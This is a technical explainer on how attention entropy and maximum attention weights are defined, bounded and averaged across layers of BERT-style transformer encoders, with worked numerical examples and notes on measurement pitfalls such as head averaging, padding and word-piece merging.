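# Attention entropy and maximum attention weights across transformer layers: how they are measured and what they show

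## How attention works in a BERT-style encoder

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, holds a list of numbers for every word in a text. It repeatedly updates each list by mixing in information from other words, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Attention entropy measures how even those proportions are, and the maximum attention weight is the largest of them. Since 2019, researchers have averaged both measures layer by layer, mostly in a model called BERT, and have interpreted the resulting curves as evidence of what each layer does.

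Google's BERT, introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is an encoder, a network that takes in a whole text and returns a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the standard size, BERT-base) for each piece of it. It does not write text. BERT is very old for the field but still widely used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports 90 million downloads of BERT-base in March 2025 alone. Newer encoders do the same kind of work, chiefly search and classification, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) still trains its encoder on BERT's main task, guessing hidden words.

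### Tokens, layers and heads

BERT works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is one token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the second piece continues a word. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which most layer-by-layer analyses of BERT's attention build on, reports that about 8% of the words in its data were split.

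The input to a BERT-style encoder includes two special tokens, [CLS] and [SEP], that don't represent words. [CLS] starts every input and [SEP] ends every segment, so an input of two passages is [CLS], first passage, [SEP], second passage, [SEP]. Like any other token, special tokens attend to other tokens and receive attention from them.

Each token enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, its position and the segment it belongs to. The position vector is needed because attention alone does not take word order into account. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics, proves that shuffling the inputs to an attention step shuffles its outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

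The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The heads in a layer process the same input in parallel, each with its own parameters. Clark and colleagues label a head by layer and number, so head 8-10 is head 10 of layer 8, and much of the later literature uses the same notation.

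### Pre-training and fine-tuning

BERT is trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. It needs no human labels because the answers to its two training tasks come from the text itself.

In masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to recover them from the text on both sides. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a placeholder, [MASK], replaces another 10% with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged. So "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin and colleagues, may become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is apple", or may stay the same. Because nothing in the input marks the swapped and unchanged tokens, training pushes the model to keep a usable representation of every token. The program never masks [CLS] or [SEP].

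In next-sentence prediction, the model receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, as it does in half of the training examples. For example, "He bought a gallon of milk" is a likely continuation of "The man went to the store", but a sentence about penguins is not. The model makes this prediction from the final vector of [CLS] alone, so training can lead the last layer to treat [CLS] differently from every other token.

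Fine-tuning follows pre-training. An engineer adds a small output layer and trains the whole model a little further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. This is quick, and Devlin and colleagues could repeat any of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google device with four specialised chips. But fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, including those that set the attention weights, so a curve measured on the pre-trained model may not hold for a fine-tuned one.

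### One head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the mechanism, and BERT takes it over almost unchanged. Take one head and one token, number $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens, whose vector on entering the layer is $x_i$. The head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and adds a learned constant vector to each product:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K + b^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V + b^V$$

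The results are the token's query, key and value vectors. In BERT-base, each vector has 64 numbers, which is 768 divided among 12 heads. The head mixes the value vectors in proportions it computes from the queries and keys.

To update token $i$, the head compares its query with the key of every token $j$ in the text, $i$ itself included. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The head then divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, which here means dividing by 8:

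$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps keep the attention weights from concentrating on a few tokens, which would lower their entropy. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores, which lead to more concentrated weights. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because they suspected that such concentrated weights would produce extremely small gradients during training.

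Next comes the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. Every weight is above zero, though it may be tiny, because exponentials are always positive. The weights from token $i$ sum to 1 because the denominator is the sum of the exponentials. Together, these weights form token $i$'s attention distribution, and token $i$ is called the query token.

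The head now adds up the value vectors in these proportions and multiplies the sum by one more matrix, the output projection, which turns 64 numbers back into 768:

$$y_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W^O$$

In the original description the layer strings the outputs of all its heads together and multiplies them by one large matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give each head its own slice of that matrix, as above, which comes to the same thing. Their version has an advantage for anyone who wants to interpret a head, because it lets them move the matrix inside the sum:

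$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Token $j$'s contribution is the product of its attention weight and a transformed vector, so the weight alone does not determine it.

The layer sums the contributions of its 12 heads and adds the total to the input vector $x_i$. This addition, called the residual connection, means that the heads modify a token's representation rather than replace it. A head whose output is close to zero barely changes the representation. But a head cannot produce such an output by lowering all of its attention weights, because they sum to 1 whether or not the text contains anything useful.

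After the addition, a normalisation step rescales the vector. The vector then enters the feed-forward block, a two-layer network that widens it to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768. This block has its own residual connection and normalisation. It processes each token separately, and only the attention heads pass information between tokens.

### A four-token example

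Suppose the text is "birds fly", which becomes four tokens when [CLS] and [SEP] are added. In one head, let the query of "fly" have invented dot products of 0, 16, 8 and 8 with the keys of [CLS], "birds", "fly" and [SEP]. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 0, 2, 1 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, so the weights are 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20. Without the division by 8, the weight on "birds" would be above 0.999.

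The other three tokens go through the same procedure with their own queries. Together the four distributions form the attention matrix of this head for this text:

| Attention from | to [CLS] | to "birds" | to "fly" | to [SEP] | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "birds" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "fly" | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
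| [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Column total | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 4.00 |

Each row holds the attention that one token gives out, and the softmax makes it sum to 1. Column totals, which measure how much attention each token receives, can vary. Here [SEP] receives 1.75, nearly three times as much as [CLS]. Because every row sums to 1, the column totals add up to the number of tokens, so one token can receive more attention only if others receive less.

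Entropy and the maximum weight describe a row of the attention matrix, while "attention to [SEP]" describes a column. The two are easy to confuse, which can mislead because rows in the same head can differ. In the example above, the [CLS] row is fairly even and the [SEP] row is very uneven, though both belong to the same head.

To convert attention weights between tokens into weights between words, Clark and colleagues sum the weights going to a split word's tokens and average the weights coming from them. Each token's row sums to 1, so adding the rows instead of averaging them would give the word's row a total of 2 or more.

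### Encoders and decoders

The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues was a translation system with an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation one token at a time. In the encoder, every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. The decoder has to predict the next token without seeing it in advance, so it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The decoder also has heads whose queries come from the translation and whose keys and values come from the source. BERT keeps only the encoder, while GPT and most of the large language models after it keep only the decoder.

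The restriction changes the weights even when the scores stay the same. If "birds fly" goes through a decoder with the scores above, "fly" can no longer attend to [SEP], and its weights become 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The weight on "birds" rises from 0.53 to 0.67 only because the weights are spread over fewer tokens. The first token of any text can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer.

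Weller and colleagues tested how much the restriction on attention matters for the finished model by training pairs of encoders and decoders that had the same data and architecture and differed only in attention pattern and training task. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, their encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after they trained the decoder further on an encoder's task.

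Encoders have also changed since BERT. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which keeps [CLS] and [SEP] but normalises vectors before the heads rather than after, and masks 30% of tokens. It also drops next-sentence prediction, which the paper says adds computation without improving accuracy, although Devlin and colleagues had found that BERT lost 3.5 points on one question-answering benchmark without it. The change that affects layer curves most directly is that only every third layer of ModernBERT lets each token attend to the whole text. In the other layers, a token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it. A curve that zigzags with a period of three layers would therefore not be very surprising in this model, and would not by itself be evidence of anything about language.

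### Why researchers read the weights

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed some attention distributions in an appendix. The weights are appealing to study because the model computes them anyway, and because they are positive shares of a fixed total, which makes them far easier to plot and compare than the 768 unlabelled numbers in a token's vector. The main practical obstacle is that not every attention routine returns the weights. In *[Whisper] Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a question on a developers' forum, a user of the speech model Whisper found that the faster routines do not return them and that only the "eager" setting does. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes that setting as a simple matrix multiplication.

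Clark and colleagues wrote that attention is "naturally interpretable because an attention weight has a clear meaning", namely how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. This correctly describes the formula for a single head, but it may not hold for the model as a whole. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of some 150 studies of BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) trace the popularity of attention as an explanation to Clark and colleagues' sentence and call the view debated, partly because nonlinear steps follow the heads in every layer.

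For a text of 128 tokens, BERT-base produces 144 attention matrices of 16,384 weights each, about 2.4 million weights in total, too many to read one by one. Entropy and the maximum weight each reduce a row of 128 weights to a single number, and averaging over heads and texts reduces these to one number per layer. Accounts disagree on whether attention becomes more or less focused in later layers. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* states, without citing a particular study, that attention is more focused in early layers than in late ones, whereas Clark and colleagues found very broad heads especially in the lower layers. The question is what we can infer about the layers' function from a rise or fall in either measure between layers.

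## What attention entropy and peak weight measure

Take one row of an attention matrix, with the weights $\alpha_{i1}, \dots, \alpha_{in}$ that token $i$ gives out in one head. The peak weight is the largest of them:

$$p_i = \max_j \alpha_{ij}$$

The attention entropy is the row's Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

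Entropy is the average surprise of drawing one token at random, with the attention weights as the probabilities. The surprise of drawing token $j$ is $-\ln \alpha_{ij}$, which is close to zero for a token with nearly all the weight and large for a token with very little. Tokens with a weight of exactly zero, such as later positions in a decoder, add nothing to the sum.

For the invented head that processed "birds fly" in the previous section, the two measures come out as follows:

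| Attention from | Weights | Peak weight | Entropy (nats) | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| "birds" | 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 3.3 |
| "fly" | 0.07, 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| [SEP] | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens have the same weight. The maximum is 1.39 nats for four tokens and 4.85 nats for 128. The peak weight ranges from $1/n$, when all tokens have the same weight, to 1, when one token has all of it. Focused attention therefore has a high peak weight and low entropy.

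### Entropy as a number of tokens

Entropy in nats is easier to interpret after exponentiating. A row that divides all its weight evenly among $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$, so $\exp(H) = k$. For an uneven row, $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of tokens, meaning the number an even row would need to have the same entropy. It need not be a whole number.

Clark and colleagues measured the entropy of attention from [CLS] alone and found an average of 3.89 nats in BERT's last layer, which corresponds to about 49 tokens. Most of their texts were 128 tokens long, so 49 tokens is 38% of the text. But 3.89 is also 80% of the maximum of 4.85 nats, and some studies would report it that way. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of language models trained to reason, uses entropy divided by $\ln n$ as its default score. Both percentages are correct, but it would be a mistake to read a normalised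 entropy of 0.80 as attention to 80% of the text. (Because 3.89 is already an average over heads and texts, 49 is a geometric mean of the effective numbers, which is lower than their ordinary mean unless they are all equal.)

Differences in units are a lesser source of error. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) defines the entropy of a row with base-2 logarithms, which gives bits instead of nats. In bits, the last-layer figure for [CLS] is 5.61 and the maximum for 128 tokens is 7. The shape of a layer curve stays the same, but applying $\exp$ to a value in bits gives a number of tokens that is far too large.

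### How far each measure constrains the other

Entropy and peak weight are related, but loosely. The lower limit on entropy is easy to derive. No weight in the row exceeds $p$, so no token has a surprise below $-\ln p$, and neither does the average:

$$H \ge -\ln p$$

The effective number of tokens is at least $1/p$. It equals $1/p$ when the head divides its attention evenly among $1/p$ tokens.

For the upper limit, go back to the random draw and split it into two steps. Find out first whether the draw produced the top token, which has probability $p$. The uncertainty about that yes-or-no question is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. If the answer is no, which happens with probability $1-p$, it remains to find out which of the other $n-1$ tokens came up. Writing $H_{\text{rest}}$ for the entropy of their weights, rescaled to sum to 1, we get

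$$H = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Since $H_{\text{rest}}$ can't exceed $\ln(n-1)$,

$$H \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(n-1)$$

This is Fano's inequality, and the proof in *Quantum information theory* uses the same split. The inequality relates the uncertainty about an unknown quantity to the probability of guessing it wrongly. Someone who always guesses the most probable value is wrong with probability $1-p$ (*Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds*, 2014), so the inequality also relates entropy to the peak weight $p$. No tighter upper limit on entropy is possible from $p$ and $n$ alone, because a row that spreads the remaining weight evenly reaches this one.

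Take a peak weight of 0.5 in a text of 128 tokens. If the other half of the weight goes to one token, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it spreads evenly over the remaining 127, the entropy is 3.12. These are the extremes, and they correspond to 2 and about 23 effective tokens. The limits for other peak weights, again with 128 tokens, are:

| Peak weight | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | Effective number of tokens |
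|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 4.68 | 10 to 108 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.20 | 4 to 66 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.12 | 2 to 23 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 1.8 to 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.4 to 2.2 |

The lowest entropies in the last two rows are above $-\ln p$. For a peak weight of 0.9, $-\ln p$ is 0.11, but the entropy is at least 0.33, its value when a single other token receives all of the remaining 0.1. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) credits Kovalevsky, Tebbe and Dwyer, and Ho and Verdú with tighter lower limits on the entropy.

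So the peak weight nearly determines the entropy when attention is very focused, but only loosely constrains it when attention is broad. A study that reports only one measure loses the most information when attention falls between these extremes.

Layer curves show averages, and the two inequalities also hold for averages if $n$ is the length of the longest text, because the lower limit is a convex function of $p$ and the upper limit a concave one. The sharper minimums in the table hold only for single rows. Clark and colleagues' last-layer average entropy of 3.89 nats therefore puts the average peak weight from [CLS] between 0.02 and 0.33. This is a wide interval, ranging from no token standing out to one token receiving a third of the attention.

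BERT's broadest heads typically give at most 10% of their attention to any single word, according to the same paper. A peak weight of 0.1 or less guarantees an entropy of at least 2.30 nats. The reverse doesn't hold, since a row with an entropy of 2.30 nats can have a peak weight of 0.66.

### Why report both

An entropy of 3.12 nats can come from a row that gives half its weight to one token and spreads the rest across many others, or from a row that divides its weight almost evenly among 23 tokens, with no weight above 0.05. The head picks out a particular token only in the first row, so entropy alone can't show whether a head does this.

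A reader who knows both $H$ and $p$ can solve the equation above for $H_{\text{rest}}$, the entropy of everything outside the top token. In the row for "birds", for example, $H$ is 1.21 and $p$ is 0.5, so $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 1.03 nats, or 2.8 effective tokens out of the other three. The result is exact for a single row but only approximate when $H$ and $p$ are averages.

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) presents Shannon entropy as one member of a larger family, the Tsallis entropies. Another member, the Gini entropy, depends on the sum of the squared weights, so a long tail of tiny weights hardly affects it. This insensitivity is also a drawback, the opposite of Shannon entropy's, because Gini entropy barely distinguishes a head that spreads half its attention over 127 tokens from one that spreads it over 60. Shannon entropy has become the usual choice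 for BERT, and there is no strong reason to replace it as long as the peak weight is reported too.

### The scores behind the weights

The weights come from a softmax, so entropy can also be written in terms of the scores $s_j$ that go into it. Since $\ln \alpha_j = s_j - \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials,

$$H = \ln Z - \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$$

Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only the differences between scores matter. When those differences are small, the formula simplifies a great deal. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, derive

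$$H \approx \ln n - \frac{v}{2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the scores in the row. The error is of the order of $M^3$, with $M$ the largest distance of any score from the mean.

Kim and colleagues expand the softmax as a series, but there is a way to see where the $v/2$ comes from without one. Start with all scores multiplied by zero, which makes the row even and the entropy $\ln n$, and turn the multiplier $\beta$ up to 1. *Jeva* (2026) gives the exact rate at which entropy changes with temperature, the number $\tau$ that divides the scores before the softmax:

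$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}(s)}{\tau^3}$$

The variance here weights each score by its attention weight. Because $\beta = 1/\tau$, entropy falls at the rate $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}(s)$ as $\beta$ rises. When the scores are small, the attention weights stay almost even as $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the weighted variance stays close to $v$. Integrating $\beta v$ over that range gives a total drop in entropy of about $v/2$.

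The scores of "fly" were 0, 2, 1 and 1. Their variance is 0.5, so the approximation gives 1.39 − 0.25 = 1.14 nats, close to the true value of 1.16. If the scores are doubled, the approximation gives 0.39, but the true value is 0.73. If they are doubled again, it gives −2.61, which is impossible because entropy can't be negative.

Kim and colleagues warn that a large variance in the scores does not necessarily imply a low entropy, because entropy also depends on the shape of their distribution. For example, two rows of 128 scores can both have a variance of 1 but very different entropies. If half the scores are +1 and half are −1, the attention is spread almost evenly and the entropy is 4.52 nats. If one score is 11.4 and the rest are 0, a single token takes 99.9% of the weight and the entropy is 0.02 nats. To measure how concentrated the attention is, Kim and colleagues recommend using the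 weights themselves, through either their entropy or the largest probability.

The variance in the temperature formula is never negative, so entropy never falls as temperature rises. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that entropy rises strictly unless all scores are equal. The peak weight falls at the same time. Lowering the temperature is the same as making every score larger by a common factor, which happens if a head's query vectors get longer. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. If layer 5 ranks the tokens exactly as layer 4 does but has query vectors twice as long, its entropy will be lower and its peak weight higher. A drop in the entropy curve can therefore come from a change of scale alone, and researchers who want to claim that a layer prefers different tokens have to check the rankings.

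How large do the scores have to be? According to a result in *Learning Less Is More* (2026), a peak weight of at least $p$ requires a gap between the highest and the lowest score of at least

$$\ln \frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

With 128 tokens, the gap has to be at least 4.84 for a peak weight of 0.5 and 7.04 for 0.9. *LM-Infinite* (2023) shows that entropy is at least $\ln n - 2B$ if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) has an earlier, more complicated bound of this kind. The limits on peak weight and entropy both depend on $n$, so the same range of scores allows less focus in a longer text.

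### What both measures discard

Attention entropy and peak weight measure how unevenly a head divides its attention, but not where that attention goes. Reordering the weights in a row changes neither measure, because the entropy formula still sums the same terms and the largest weight is the same.

Entropy and peak weight don't record which tokens receive the attention, which is usually what people want to know. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that give most of their attention to the previous token, a head (8-10) in which the object of a verb attends to the verb, and heads that give most of their attention to [SEP]. These patterns are very different, and attending to [SEP] may serve no function. Yet if each head gave 0.9 of its attention to its preferred token and spread the rest evenly over a text of 128 tokens, all of them would have a peak weight of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.81 nats.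 Averaging over texts or layers can't recover the difference, because both measures have already discarded it.

Both measures are also computed separately for each row, so they don't show whether the tokens of a text all attend to the same place or each to a different one. Neither measure depends on the value vectors.

### Quantities with similar names

Even "attention entropy" doesn't always refer to the quantity defined above. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy. Suppose 12 heads each put all their weight on a different token. Every head has an entropy of 0, but the averaged row spreads its weight evenly over 12 tokens and has an entropy of 2.48 nats. The entropy of the average is never below the average entropy, and Correia and colleagues use the gap between the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to measure how much the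 heads' weights differ. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also tests a version that keeps only the $k$ largest weights and one that keeps only the first 256 positions. Numbers from such versions can't be compared directly with Clark and colleagues'.

*Value Residual Learning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures a different quantity, the entropy of the attention that tokens receive, which is labelled "Attention Entropy" in one figure. The paper averages the attention each token receives over all query tokens, rescales the averages to sum to 1 and takes their entropy. This describes the columns of the attention matrix rather than the rows. The text associates higher entropy with attention that clusters on specific tokens, but under the paper's formula, entropy is highest when all tokens receive the same amount of attention.

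Since the column shares are the average of the rows, column entropy can't be lower than the average row entropy, but it can be much higher. In a head where every token attends to its predecessor, each row is highly focused, yet nearly every token receives the same amount of attention.

"Confidence" has at least two meanings in this literature. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, a study of translation models, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) define a head's confidence as its maximum attention weight, or peak weight, averaged over the tokens of a set of evaluation sentences. They leave out the end-of-sentence token because "it is not a real token". This exclusion can make a large difference. A head that gives 0.9 to the end-of-sentence token has a high peak weight, but only the largest of its remaining weights, at most 0.1, counts towards its confidence. Voita and colleagues also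 point out that some earlier studies took the maximum over heads, so the meaning of "maximum attention weight" also needs checking.

Correia and colleagues define confidence more narrowly. For a head that attends to the previous token, it is the average weight on that token, whether or not that weight is the largest in the row. In their ordinary softmax model, three heads of this type had a median confidence of 93.5%.

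Two invented heads show the differences most clearly. Both process 128 tokens with a single [SEP] at the end, and in each head every token puts 0.9 of its attention on its target and spreads the rest evenly. Voita and colleagues' definition leaves out the end-of-sentence token, so for an encoder like BERT the table leaves out [SEP] instead. It also ignores the first token, which has no predecessor.

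| Quantity | Target is [SEP] | Target is the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Peak weight | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of attention received | 0.81 | about 4.85 |
| Confidence (Voita and colleagues) | below 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Confidence (Correia and colleagues) | below 0.001 | 0.90 |

Attention entropy and peak weight describe how a head distributes its weight over the tokens of the input text. They are different from the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. When BERT fills in a hidden word, it assigns a probability to each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the entropy of those probabilities is at most 10.3 nats. A head can put almost all its weight on [SEP], with an attention entropy near 0, while the output entropy is close to its maximum.

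## How averaging and text length shape a layer curve

Entropy and peak weight each describe one row of one attention matrix, but a point on a layer curve summarises a great many rows. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens, which yields up to 1.5 million rows in every layer. The safest way to reduce them to one number is to compute the entropy of each row first and average afterwards:

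$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\;\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} H_i^{(t,h)}$$

Here $H_i^{(t,h)}$ is the entropy of row $i$ in head $h$ for text $t$, $n_t$ is the length of that text, and $T$ is the number of texts. The same formula works for the peak weight. For a curve of one token type, the innermost average includes only rows of that type.

The innermost average divides by the length of the text, so every text counts equally. Pooling all the rows instead would give longer texts more influence. If a 128-token text has a mean entropy of 3 nats and a 32-token text has a mean of 2, the formula gives 2.5 and pooling gives 2.8.

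### Averaging the weights before taking the entropy

Some studies average the attention weights across heads before computing the entropy, which tends to raise the entropy and lower the peak weight. If one head puts all its weight on "birds" and another puts all its weight on "fly", the mean entropy is 0 and the mean peak weight is 1. Averaging the weights first gives an entropy of ln 2 (0.69 nats) and a peak weight of 0.5, even though neither head divides its attention between the two words.

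The entropy of the averaged row can exceed the mean entropy of the individual heads by at most the logarithm of the number of heads, and the two are equal when all heads have the same weights. If a curve of averaged-row entropy rises from one layer to the next, the heads may have become broader or less alike, and the curve doesn't show which.

*EMAformer* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* average attention across heads before computing entropy. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) computes an entropy for each head and position, then averages. Numbers from the two procedures are not comparable, even for the same model and texts.

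Averaging the matrices over texts before computing entropy can inflate it even more. Position 7 may hold a verb in one text and a comma in the next. A head that always puts all its weight on the verb has an entropy of 0 in every text, but the averaged matrix spreads that weight over every position where a verb occurred. Averaging over 1,000 texts can add up to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This is more than the maximum entropy for 128 tokens, so at that length the averaged matrix could be uniform even if every row in every text puts all its weight on one token. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, avoids this problem by computing entropy for each sample and then averaging.

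*Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), a paper on fairness in language models, adds another step. Following Attanasio and colleagues (2022), it averages the weights over heads and then passes them through a second softmax. This softmax is unnecessary because the averaged weights already sum to 1. It also flattens the distribution, because it treats the weights as scores, which can differ by at most 1. For a text of 128 tokens, a row with all its weight on one token has an entropy of 4.844 nats after the second softmax, close to the maximum of 4.852. Values from this procedure therefore depend almost entirely on the length of the text.

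### The spread within a layer

A layer's mean entropy can describe the layer poorly even when entropy is computed before averaging. For example, six heads at 0 nats and six at 4 nats have the same mean as twelve heads at 2 nats.

Averaging entropy over the heads in a layer can hide large differences between them. The model that Gupta and colleagues study has three heads per layer, and on one of their two datasets the first-layer heads have normalised entropies of 0.22, 0.61 and 0.22. The mean is 0.35, which does not match any of the three. In long-context language models, *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) finds some heads whose entropy stays close to zero for every query token and others whose entropy changes from one query token to the next. For the second group, even averaging a single head's entropy over query tokens hides this variation.

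*RealFormer* (He, Ravula and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail than a layer average by plotting, for each head of a BERT-base model, the distribution of entropies over the tokens of 8,192 held-out examples. It groups the heads by median entropy: below 1.5 nats, between 1.5 and 4.5, and above 4.5. The boundaries correspond to about 4.5 and 90 effective tokens. If a layer had heads only in the lowest and highest groups, its mean entropy could easily fall in the middle range, where it has no heads.

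### Which token attends, and which token receives

Researchers who draw separate curves for [CLS], [SEP], punctuation and other tokens can group by the query token or by the token that receives the attention. Entropy and peak weight each describe one query token's attention weights, so a curve of "entropy for [SEP]" has to group by the query token. Clark and colleagues combine the two groupings by computing each head's average attention to [SEP], first from all tokens and then from [SEP] alone.

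Separate curves for each token type are worth plotting because rare types barely affect the overall mean. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, including two [SEP] tokens, and the [SEP] rows have an entropy of 0 while all the others have 3 nats. The overall mean is 2.95 nats, which doesn't reveal that [SEP] behaves differently. However, the curves for rare types are based on smaller samples. A text has only one [CLS] row per head, so 1,000 texts of this length provide 1,000 [CLS] rows per head and more than 100 times as many rows for ordinary words.

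The attention a token type receives should be corrected for how often that type occurs. If a type accounts for $m$ of the $n$ tokens in a text, perfectly even attention would give it a share of $m/n$. Clark and colleagues put this chance level at about 1/64, or 1.6%, for [SEP], which occurs twice in 128 tokens. They found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], which is over 32 times chance.

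Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, of which 12 are punctuation marks and 2 are [SEP], and a head gives 20% of its attention to punctuation and 10% to [SEP]. Punctuation receives 2.1 times its chance level and [SEP] receives 6.4 times. The chance level also changes with text length. For two [SEP] tokens, it is 1/64 in a text of 128 tokens and 1/16 in a text of 32. A study with texts of mixed lengths should therefore compute the chance level for each text.

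In a decoder, $m/n$ is the wrong chance level because every token can attend to the first token, but only the last token can attend to the last. This makes early tokens look important even in an untrained model. If every token of a 128-token text divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives 4.2% of all attention, more than five times 1/128.

### Split words, padding and special tokens

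Adding up the weights that go to the pieces of a split word can only lower the entropy and raise the peak weight. If the two pieces of "flightless" receive 0.3 each and "birds" receives 0.4, the peak weight is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09 nats. After merging the pieces, the peak weight is 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 nats, and the most attended word is "flightless" instead of "birds". Averaging the rows that come from the pieces tends to raise the entropy and lower the peak weight, for the same reason that averaging heads does.

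Merging word pieces should have little effect on a layer mean in English. When two pieces merge, the entropy falls by at most 0.69 times the weight they receive together, so if 15% of a row's weight goes to words split in two, merging lowers its entropy by at most about 0.10 nats. The effect is larger in texts full of technical terms and in languages that the vocabulary covers badly, because more words are split. Clark and colleagues introduce merging for their tests of grammar, which need a prediction for each word.

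Padding can cause larger errors. To process several texts at once, programs extend the shorter ones to a common length with padding tokens and block attention to the padding. The padding tokens still have their own rows, and an average that includes those rows includes attention from tokens that aren't in the text. Normalising by the padded length also distorts entropy. An even row over 32 real tokens has an entropy of 3.47 nats. Dividing by ln 32 gives 1, but if the text is padded to 128 tokens, dividing by ln 128 gives 0.71, which makes perfectly even attention look somewhat focused. *Should We Attend More or Less?* avoids this normalisation error by counting only the real tokens.

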